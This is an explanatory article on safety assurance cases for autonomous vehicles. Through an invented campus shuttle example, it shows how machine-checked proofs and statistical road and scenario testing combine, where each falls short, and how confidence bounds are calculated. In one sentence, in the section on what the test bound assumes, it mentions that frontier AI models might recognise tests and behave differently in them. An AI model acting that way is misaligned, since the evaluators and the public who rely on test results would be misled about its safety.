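# Combining proof-based and statistical evidence in assurance cases for autonomous systems

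## What an assurance case is and where proof and testing enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Regulators, independent assessors and the operator's managers use it to decide whether a reactor, railway or driverless vehicle may go into service. For an autonomous system, a mathematical proof may cover one or two small components, while the evidence for everything else comes from road tests and simulation. It is not obvious how to combine a theorem and a count of test miles to support a single claim about safety.

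Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an assurance case consists of claims, an argument and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle stops for pedestrians". Evidence is a record that somebody can inspect, such as a test log or a proof file. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims. It usually has several layers, in which narrower claims support broader ones and evidence supports the narrowest. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, point out that every step also depends on assumptions, so the higher claim follows only if the narrower claims are true and the assumptions hold. Their example is a component that detects workers with an infrared camera. It works only if body heat shows through a worker's clothes, so the safety of the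 machine may depend on a rule about clothing.

### Where safety cases came from

British safety cases grew largely out of accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces their history through six UK industries. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Nuclear Installations Act 1959 introduced licensing and with it a duty to produce a safety case, which ONR, the nuclear regulator, still enforces through site licence conditions. The release at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to laws on major accident hazards. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, a disaster that killed 167 people, according to HSE, the workplace safety regulator. The railways adopted them in 1994 because privatisation had divided one network among many companies, and someone had to show that the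 parts were safe together. Defence procurement followed in 1996.

These regimes are goal-based, meaning that the regulator sets a goal and the manufacturer must argue that its design reaches it. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator writes technical requirements and the manufacturer shows that it has met them. The goal-based approach suits new technology, for which nobody has yet written good requirements, but it puts a heavy load on whoever reviews the argument. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because it seemed plainly better to write safety reasoning down than to leave it implicit. Aircraft themselves, as opposed to ground systems, do not need a safety case to be certified, and airliners have extremely low accident rates.

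Regulators of driverless vehicles have nonetheless chosen this route. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses safety cases to evaluate them (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). California's rules of April 2026 require a structured safety case before commercial deployment and, for light-duty vehicles, 50,000 test miles with a safety driver aboard and another 50,000 without one (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable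 risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials as the means of showing this, and all three are forms of testing. A manufacturer that also has a proof must explain in the safety case what the proof contributes.

### A driverless shuttle

To illustrate the terms, this section uses an invented example, a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a fixed loop on a university campus at no more than 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Its perception software is a neural network that turns camera and laser readings into a list of obstacles with their distances. A planner, which is a large and complex program, chooses the path and speed. A runtime monitor sits between the planner and the brakes. Runtime monitors check a system while it operates and intervene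 when it violates a stated condition. This one is a few hundred lines of code. Several times a second, it checks whether the nearest reported obstacle in the shuttle's path is within the shuttle's stopping distance. If so, it overrides the planner and applies full braking.

The textbook stopping distance for a shuttle moving at speed *v* that brakes at rate *b* after a delay *T* is *vT* + *v*²/2*b*. At 6 metres per second, with half a second of delay and braking of 3 metres per second squared, that gives 3 + 6 = 9 metres. But if the planner can accelerate the shuttle at a rate *a* during the delay, the distance becomes *vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*, which is about 10.2 metres when *a* is 1 metre per second squared. A monitor built on the first formula could therefore brake more than a metre too late. Testers might never see this error, because the planner would have to accelerate towards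 an obstacle during that half-second. An attempt to prove that the shuttle always stops in time would fail until somebody corrected the formula.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof of this kind. It shows that a model or program satisfies a specification, which is a precise written statement of required behaviour. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) points out that the informal requirement that a robot should not collide with obstacles leaves room to argue that some collision was the lesser evil, whereas a logical formula does not. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that a broad class of robot controllers never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof covers every permitted speed at once, in a model that includes both the control decisions and the physical motion. The specification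 for the shuttle's monitor is more modest and requires it to command full braking whenever perception reports an obstacle within stopping distance. A monitor that braked constantly would also satisfy this specification. In the ground robot study, a second set of proofs guards against such useless solutions by showing that a safe robot can still reach its destination.

In testing, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is designed to work. For the shuttle, these are the campus loop, its speed limit, daylight and no snow. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in real use, including how often a cyclist cuts in or a child runs out from behind a parked van. Two campuses could fall within the same ODD but have quite different operational profiles if only one was next to a primary school.

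Given an operational profile, engineers can define the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. For the shuttle, a demand occurs when an obstacle comes into its path, and a failure is a collision with that obstacle. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for stricter assurance cases, states that random tests can justify a claim about the pfd if they follow the operational profile. Test engineers like to pick difficult situations, which is a good way to find faults, but the share of failures in a hand-picked set is not an estimate of the pfd.

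### Two kinds of uncertainty

Proofs and tests also address different kinds of uncertainty. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017), a paper on the risk of collisions in orbit, defines aleatory uncertainty as the result of random variation in the thing under study, and epistemic uncertainty as the result of imperfect knowledge about it. Whether somebody will step in front of the shuttle on its third lap tomorrow is aleatory, and no study of the shuttle will settle it. Whether the perception network recognises a person carrying a sheet of plywood is mostly epistemic. The network is already trained, so its behaviour is fixed, but the engineers do not know what it is and might find out by testing it with people carrying plywood.

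A pfd measures aleatory uncertainty, but its value is fixed and nobody knows it exactly. The statement "we are 95% confident that the pfd is below one in a thousand" therefore expresses both kinds of uncertainty, since one in a thousand is an aleatory figure and 95% is an epistemic one. More testing can raise the confidence, but it doesn't change the pfd unless someone fixes the faults it finds.

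A program either meets its specification or does not, so a proof bears only on epistemic doubt. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) expresses the remaining doubt as the probability that the software is free of faults, which allows proofs and tests to be combined in one calculation. This step is contentious. The two kinds of probability follow the same mathematics, but the satellite paper notes that only the epistemic kind is controversial. *Assurance 2.0* offers a pattern that keeps the two in separate legs of the argument, but concedes that engineers sometimes need both in one framework because they interact.

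### The shuttle's case as a diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the current version. GSN has six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
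| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe on the campus loop |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How narrower goals support a broader one | Argue over the monitor and over the whole vehicle |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | The proof file |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | Scope, or the meaning of a term | The ODD |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support on purpose | The brakes deliver 3 metres per second squared |
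| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | Perception and planner are too complex to prove |

Arrows with solid heads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads lead to context, assumptions and justifications. Loops are not allowed, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

The top goal in the shuttle's diagram is that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the campus loop. Two context boxes sit beside the goal. One contains the ODD, and the other defines "acceptably safe" as a maximum rate of collisions. The strategy below the goal, shown with its justification, is to argue over the monitor and over the whole vehicle. The diagram then divides into two branches.

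The left-hand branch begins with the goal that the shuttle stops short of any stationary obstacle in its path, whatever the planner commands. This goal depends on the assumptions that perception reports every such obstacle, at the right distance, while the shuttle still has room to stop, and that the brakes work as specified. Below it is the narrower goal that the monitor commands full braking whenever perception reports an obstacle within stopping distance. The narrower goal depends on the assumption that the program running on the shuttle matches the one in the proof, and its only supporting solution is the proof file.

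The goal on the right is that the whole shuttle, in use on its loop, collides on no more than a stated fraction of demands. Its two solutions are the road-test log and the simulator results. Its assumptions are that the tests follow the operational profile and that the simulator is realistic enough for its results to count as evidence.

### Why the top claim needs both branches

If the perception network fails to recognise a grey bollard on a dull afternoon, the monitor receives no report, the shuttle does not brake, and it hits the bollard. The proof is still correct because its specification covers only reported obstacles, but an assumption higher up the left-hand branch has failed. This weakness is common in such designs. In an emergency-braking case study in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), the vehicle also does not brake if the learned detector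 misses the obstacle. Misses are too frequent to ignore. In 2022, Adler and Klaes compared typical error rates of learned models with the strictest level in functional safety standards, which sets a target of between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Models for common classification tasks were wrong between one time in ten and one time in a thousand. The standards apply that target to random hardware faults and have no equivalent for software, but even the lowest of those error rates was ten times the highest rate the target allows.

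Proving the perception network correct would close the gap, but *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why full proofs of systems with learned components have stayed out of reach. Learned components are hard to reason about, real surroundings are hard to describe in a form that verification tools can use, and each round of retraining can invalidate the proof. Nobody has a formula for "pedestrian" in terms of pixels either, so there is no specification to prove the network against. Its example is an emergency brake much like the shuttle's, which the paper divides in a similar way. One can prove that the controller brakes when the measured distance is too short, since this does not depend on the surroundings. Perception needs tests, at least in conditions for which the sensor makers offer no guarantee.

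Tests of the whole shuttle do cover the bollard case, because they exercise perception, planner, monitor and brakes together and count a collision whatever its cause. But they support only a claim about the rate of collisions, and only for situations like those in the sample. If the test period included just two dull afternoons, the log provides little evidence about how the shuttle performs in those conditions. After the engineers retrain the perception network, the log describes an earlier version of the shuttle, while the proof about the monitor still holds because the monitor's code hasn't changed.

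The case needs the proof because "acceptably safe" usually means a rate of serious accidents far lower than any affordable amount of testing can demonstrate. If the road tests alone supported a low enough collision rate, the proof would be unnecessary, since the tests exercised the monitor along with everything else. When they don't, the proof has to make up the difference, and it can do so only for collisions in which perception reported the obstacle. The share of the remaining collisions that meet this condition depends on how often perception misses obstacles, which someone has to measure.

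The diagram records the claim that the two branches together are enough for the top goal, but not the reasoning behind it. SCSC is explicit that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram also uses the same kind of arrow for the theorem and the test log. Any reasons for believing that the two are enough together have to come from outside the main argument, for example from a confidence argument, which sets out separately why the evidence and the reasoning deserve trust.

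## What a proof about one component establishes

The theorem about the shuttle's monitor is a statement about mathematical objects that stand for the shuttle. Engineers build it up in steps. They first write a model of the monitor, which can be an abstract algorithm, a design diagram or the program code itself. Here it is a function M that takes the speed *v* and the distance *d* to the nearest reported obstacle and returns a braking command. Next comes the specification, full braking whenever *d* ≤ *s*(*v*), where *s*(*v*) is the stopping distance. They then write down the assumptions A about everything outside the model, for example that the speed reading is correct. Finally, a tool checks that the model meets the specification in every case that the assumptions allow:

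For all *v* and *d*, if A(*v*, *d*) holds and *d* ≤ *s*(*v*), then M(*v*, *d*) = full braking.

The theorem covers every speed and distance, but it is conditional on A. If the speedometer reads low, A is false, and the theorem, though still true, does not show that the shuttle will brake in time.

*What Use is Verified Software?* (Rushby, 2007) compares what several kinds of tool that produce such results can cover. Static analysis runs almost automatically on large executable programs, but it guarantees only shallow properties, such as that a program never divides by zero. A sound analysis never passes a program that contains the kind of error it checks for, but it usually raises false alarms as a result. Theorem proving can establish much stronger properties, such as that an algorithm achieves its purpose, but often only for small programs in abstract form and with a skilled person guiding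 the proof. Model checking explores every reachable state of a model. When a property fails, it returns the steps that led to the failure, so engineers also use it to find bugs and generate tests.

Even a shallow property can be informative when it fails. Static analysis has found bugs in avionics code that had passed the testing for the highest level of US certification. Rushby suspects this is because the analysis considers every possible execution, including those that neither the developer nor the tester had thought of. A successful proof of a shallow property is less informative. For example, proving that a monitor never divides by zero doesn't show that it will brake when it should.

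### How a proof can mislead

Two years later, Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) listed the hazards for an assessor to consider before relying on a proof. One is that the requirements are wrong. The shuttle's monitor brakes for obstacles in its path, which does not prevent a collision with a cyclist approaching from the side. Rushby thinks wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, yet he leaves them out of his account of formal verification. He expects verified software to consist mostly of small monitors and backups whose requirements come straight from the safety case. An error in those requirements would discredit the whole case, with or without a proof, and the remedy is a better analysis of what can go wrong.

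Engineers may also translate good requirements into bad formulas. For example, one assumption might require the shuttle to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, while another, added later for wet roads, limits braking to 2.5. No shuttle can satisfy both, and a theorem prover can derive anything from a contradiction, including a false claim that the shuttle is safe. Engineers can rule out such contradictions by finding a model that satisfies all the assumptions.

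More often the formulas are consistent but do not mean what their author intended. Researchers ran mechanised analysis on a number of hand-checked specifications, some from industry, and found flaws in most of them. Rushby recommends challenging a specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, checking that things that ought to fail do fail, and executing it on examples. Such a challenge would expose the monitor that satisfies its specification by braking constantly.

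The running program may also differ from the verified model. A programmer may translate a verified algorithm into C by hand and introduce a mistake, or the processor may round numbers that the model treats as exact. In the shuttle's model, *d* is a real number. On the processor it is a floating-point number, which can take the special value "not a number", and any test of whether that value is less than or equal to another returns false. A monitor that brakes only if *d* ≤ *s*(*v*) would then not brake. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, cite a robotics system in which such a value could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

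Research projects have closed this gap by also verifying the underlying software and hardware, but this is impractical for most products. Rushby's compromise is to generate tests from the most detailed formal specification and run them on the real platform. The specification then also serves as the test oracle, the rule for deciding whether a result is correct. He wants thorough testing even where the verification is comprehensive, because tests also check the assumptions behind the proofs.

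The last hazard is that the theorem prover may be unsound and accept a false theorem. Theorem provers are often far more complex than the programs they verify, so some designers confine the logic that soundness depends on to a small kernel. HOL Light's kernel has about 400 lines, and a strengthened version of HOL Light has proved the kernel sound. A prover can also log its proof for a simpler, independent program to check.

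Rushby ranks the ways formal verification can go wrong, putting wrong formalisation first, gaps in coverage second and unsound tools a distant third. He knew of no false theorem from a major verification system that had come into wider use. He bases the ranking on his own experience and offers it to help assessors set a probability of perfection, the chance that a piece of software will never fail in its intended use.

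### Where the faults in verified software were

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such faults in the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These programs keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The servers coordinate by following a set of rules, called a protocol, which each program's developers had proved correct. A thin layer of mostly unverified code, the shim layer, connects each protocol to the network and the disk.

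Fonseca and colleagues reviewed the code and specifications and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They ran the programs under awkward but permitted conditions, such as duplicated network packets and incomplete disk writes. They searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
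|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server. Verdi cleared its old disk snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can drop or repeat messages, and a repeated update could overwrite a newer one. One Verdi crash happened inside code generated from the verified part. A recursive function ran out of stack memory when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

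The specification bug in IronFleet shows that challenging a specification can reveal a missing requirement. Applications usually need each request to take effect exactly once, and IronFleet's program ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues removed this guarantee by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification did not require it. The developers replied that they had known of the omission and did not consider it a bug.

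The worst tool bug was in a build script. Whenever the underlying prover crashed, the script misread the verifier's output and reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. Another bug, incompatible libraries in the distributed package, made the prover crash. Neither bug was in the part of the tools that does the logical reasoning.

These counts do not follow Rushby's order. Gaps in coverage account for 11 of the 16 bugs, and the tools account for more bugs than the specifications do. However, three prototypes are too few to overturn his ranking, and the categories overlap. For example, the bug caused by Chapar's wrong assumption of a reliable network was also a case of missing code. The study also left out the operating systems and the hardware.

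For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. They warn against comparing bug totals with those of the verified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. The 12 protocol bugs make up about 2% of the 555 sampled reports, while data storage and management tools account for 70%. A protocol bug may do more harm than a bug in a management tool, but a proof of the protocol would not have prevented most of the reported bugs.

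An earlier experiment on C compilers had found a similar pattern with far more testing. The testers compiled randomly generated C programs with different compilers and looked for crashes and differing outputs. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 of these bugs in CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Six of CompCert's bugs silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which processes the source program first. Two more arose because the formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number, though the next program in the chain caught the resulting errors.

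The testers found bugs in the middle stages, which optimise the code, of every compiler except CompCert, where proofs covered those stages. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to part of the front end. By early 2011 the testers had spent about six processor-years testing CompCert and could no longer get its development version to generate wrong code.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the clean record of verified code to redundancy. Such code violates a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the tool hides it. In the shuttle, the code most like a shim layer carries the obstacle list from perception to the monitor and the command from the monitor to the brakes. If a crowded pavement made the list too long for its buffer and the software cut off the end, the monitor would work correctly but on an incomplete list. Testing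 can concentrate on this small amount of code. A toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built on this principle detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

### Proofs about neural networks

A trained neural network is also a program with an exact mathematical description, so tools can prove things about it. The property that researchers study most is local robustness, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define for a single example. Take an image *x*₀ that the network *f* correctly assigns to class *c*. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if

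*f*(*x*) = *c* for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε.

Under the most common measure of distance, this means that the answer stays the same even if every pixel changes at once, each by any amount up to ε.

No tool can try all those images one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the output. Suppose two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes their sum and difference, then adds the two results. The output is 2*x*₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only ranges puts both the sum and the difference between −2 and 2, and therefore the output between −4 and 4. That bound is correct but twice as wide as necessary. If the property requires an output below 3, the verifier can only return "unknown". Better methods carry formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂ through the layers, which keeps the bounds tighter but takes more memory. A complete verifier also divides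 the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation on each until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 researchers used a tool called Reluplex to check 45 small networks that issue this advice. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write a property as a range of distances, angles and speeds together with a condition on the advisories. They also had a specification to work from before the networks existed because, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, conventional software had already implemented ACAS Xu as a large lookup table.

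The first checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks are now one of the smaller problem sets in an annual competition for verifiers, with a limit of just under two minutes per property, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) records eight teams and 25 problem sets, and the competition grew to 13 tools and 30 problem sets in 2026. The 2026 winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

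That success rate does not carry over to networks in general. Whoever proposes a problem set also chooses its size and time limits, and the entrants vote on which sets go into the main track. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because a question about one altered pixel is much easier than a question about all of them. Ladner and colleagues' figures for six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify give a better indication. The best of these classified 84% of small test photographs correctly, but the verifier could prove only 66% both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. When the allowed change was 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness as well for 35%. For a wider network at 2/255, the verifier left 14% of the questions undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

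These photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels. The competition's version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also tests its new method on two standard collections of small images. Graphics memory is one practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a network with a single very wide hidden layer, and halved this by splitting the work between two processors.

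The hazards Rushby describes also apply here. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds, so the two can give different results near a decision boundary. Verifiers can also return incorrect results. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the competition winner, 94 for the fourth-placed tool and 955 for the last-placed tool, whose author reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. They list none for the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI programming assistant. These counts include both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. They may be too low, because the organisers rarely know the correct answer in advance and so can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

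One entrant searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it has found rule out a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, so in an assurance case they belong with the test results, however the tool labels them. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can check, which is one of the remedies Rushby suggested for theorem provers.

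### Why "detects every pedestrian" has no usable specification

Proving the shuttle's perception network correct would require a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. No such formula exists, so faster verifiers would not be enough. The formula would have to include people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by a van and people carrying plywood, and exclude statues and posters. Writing it would mean solving the problem the network is there to solve. Engineers therefore prove other properties, each of which leaves part of the original claim unproven.

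Local robustness replaces the formula with a set of labelled images and a small region around each. The proofs hold within those regions, but almost all future images will lie outside them. Bloomfield and colleagues add that pixel distance is a poor measure of what people see, since two images equally far from the original can look almost identical to it or plainly different. An attacker also doesn't need subtle changes and can simply cover a stop sign. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that they know of no claim in an autonomous system's safety case that local robustness would support. This goes slightly too far, because a proof could support the narrow claim that sensor noise below a certain level does not change the result on a given set of images. It would not support the assumption the monitor depends on, which is that perception reports every obstacle.

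Other properties describe physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel noise. In one problem set from the 2026 competition, an indoor robot's camera moves slightly, and the proofs must cover every image along the movement. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example distance.

The substitute closest to the shuttle's needs uses a second neural network to define the images. This generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle that far ahead. The verifier then checks that the distance estimated from the picture stays close to the input distance for every combination of the five numbers within a small range. This property concerns obstacle perception, and with only five inputs it is much easier to verify than one about thousands of independent pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can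 produce, at 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. If the generator never produces a grey bollard on a dull afternoon, the proof does not cover one. Engineers have to collect images on the campus to find out whether the generator's pictures match what the shuttle's camera will record.

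## What sampling the whole system establishes

Road tests of the whole shuttle don't require a formula that defines "pedestrian", but any claim they support about future trips is statistical, and its strength depends on the number of tests.

### How much a clean record supports

Suppose that the shuttle fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of what happened on other demands. The chance that it completes *n* demands without a collision is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run would be. Engineers look for the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

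(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, all *n* tests would pass less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

After 3,000 demands without a collision, the operator can therefore claim a pfd below one in 1,000. Claiming a pfd below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands without a collision. A single collision raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so claiming a pfd below one in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 demands.

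The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this shuttle meets the claim. That probability also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that various standards call for confidence in the first sense. Bayesian methods, including conservative Bayesian inference, use prior knowledge and can sometimes justify a claim with fewer tests.

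The same formula works for miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock divided 3 by the death rate on US roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, to get a requirement of about 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Even then, the result would show only that the cars were no worse than the average human driver. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

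Aviation has far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a claim of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and found that testing it could take 114,000 years. That is a billion hours, the average wait for one failure at that rate. A failure-free run of that length would give only about 63% confidence in the claim, and 95% would take three times as long. Even with 1,000 copies running in parallel, reaching 95% would take more than three centuries.

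### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds only if the tests follow the operational profile, the tests are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the test oracle labels every result correctly. A software update or a move to a new city can undermine all four.

Suppose the shuttle hits one in 100 of the children who run into its path and handles every other demand perfectly. On the first campus, a child accounts for one demand in 1,000, so the pfd is one in 100,000. On a campus next to a primary school, a child might account for one demand in 20. The pfd there is one in 2,000, which is 50 times higher with the same software. An update can change the profile too, since a planner that pulls out more readily at junctions creates situations that the previous version never met. The assumption also fails if a system recognises tests and behaves differently in them, which is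 a concern with frontier AI models.

Tests that resemble each other are not independent. If the shuttle passes the same parked van 20 times in a morning, the log records 20 demands, but the last 19 add little information. If all 3,000 demands came in groups of 20 near-identical ones, they would be worth about 150 tests, and the bound would be 2% instead of 0.1%. A service in a new city often starts on a few streets, which produces this repetition. An update may also give every vehicle in a fleet the same new fault. If 100 of them then meet the same confusing roadworks, the result is closer to one test than to 100.

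Strictly speaking, every update also resets *n* to zero. If the operator used six software versions during the 3,000 demands, 500 demands for each, the current version has a bound of 3/500, or 0.6%. Retraining the perception network for a new city has the same effect. Pooling the versions gives a tighter bound, but on an average that includes software no longer in use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, pools its releases because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a useful approximation. That approximation needs evidence beyond the mileage, such as evidence that an update did not make the vehicle worse.

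Even when a failure is defined as a collision, the oracle depends on somebody deciding which contacts count. If the vehicle's own software detects them, an update that overlooks light contacts will make the vehicle look safer. The definition may also change when the fleet enters a new city. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), point out that the damage threshold for a police-reported crash was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas. They also read the descriptions of 736 incidents that operators of automated vehicles had reported to the federal government, and judged that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them to the police. The same fleet could therefore have more than four times as many crashes under one definition as under another.

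### Testing by scenario instead of by mile

Driving hundreds of millions of test miles is expensive and risky, so the industry has come to favour scenario-based testing, in which engineers set up difficult situations, usually in a simulator or on a test track. A logical scenario describes a family of situations, such as a child running out from behind a van between 3 and 15 metres ahead. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a value, for example a child 8 metres ahead and a shuttle travelling at 6 metres per second. In these terms, mile-based testing draws concrete scenarios at random from the operational profile.

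Zhao and colleagues define the probability of failure per scenario (pfs) as the chance that the vehicle fails in a concrete scenario drawn from that profile:

pfs = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*.

The integral runs over all concrete scenarios *x* in the ODD. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the vehicle fails in *x* and 0 otherwise. *Op*(*x*) describes how often *x* occurs in real use. The pfs is therefore a pfd in which each scenario counts as one demand. A pass rate on a list of hard scenarios leaves out *Op*, so it is not an estimate of the pfs.

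For this reason, among others, Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing cannot yet answer four questions:

- When should testing stop? There are too many combinations to test them all, and measures of coverage depend on arbitrary choices about how to divide continuous quantities such as distance.
- How much risk remains afterwards? Full coverage shows which parts of the ODD the engineers have exercised, but not how often the vehicle will fail there.
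- Does it improve safety more than ordinary driving does? It may find more faults, but they may be faults that hardly matter. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.
- How does the realism of a simulator affect the estimate of risk?

To investigate the third question, Zhao and colleagues adapted a model from software testing. In its simplest form, the vehicle has one fault, which makes it fail in a fraction *q* of real scenarios. If a test triggers the fault, the engineers remove it completely without adding another. After *t* random tests, the expected pfs is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ, because the fault survives only if every test misses it. In scenario-based testing, if *m* tests could trigger the fault and each has a chance *d* of doing so, the expected pfs is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵐ.

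If the fault is equally easy to trigger in every logical scenario, then *m* equals *t*, and scenario-based testing does better exactly when *d* is larger than *q*. If the fault affects only one logical scenario, the outcome depends on how common that scenario is. For example, with a budget of 10,000 tests, scenario-based testing might run 100 tests in each of 100 logical scenarios, and the fault might cause a failure in 2% of the concrete scenarios within one of them.

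| | Affected scenario is 1 in 10,000 of real situations | Affected scenario is 1 in 10 of real situations |
|---|---|---|
| pfs before testing | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance that mile-based testing finds the fault | 2% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that scenario-based testing finds the fault | 87% | 87% |

Scenario-based testing is much better when the situation affected by a fault is rare. When the situation is common, random driving covers it about 1,000 times, while scenario-based testing devotes 99% of its effort to other situations and has a 13% chance of missing a serious fault. Neither method is always better, and engineers cannot know in advance which kind of fault they have. Real repairs may also be incomplete or introduce new faults, which this simple version of the model leaves out.

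### Accelerated tests and simulation fidelity

Importance sampling allows engineers to concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the pfs. They draw scenarios from a distribution *g*(*x*) that contains many more of these situations than real traffic does, then correct for this by giving each failure a weight:

pfs ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *Op*(*xᵢ*)/*g*(*xᵢ*).

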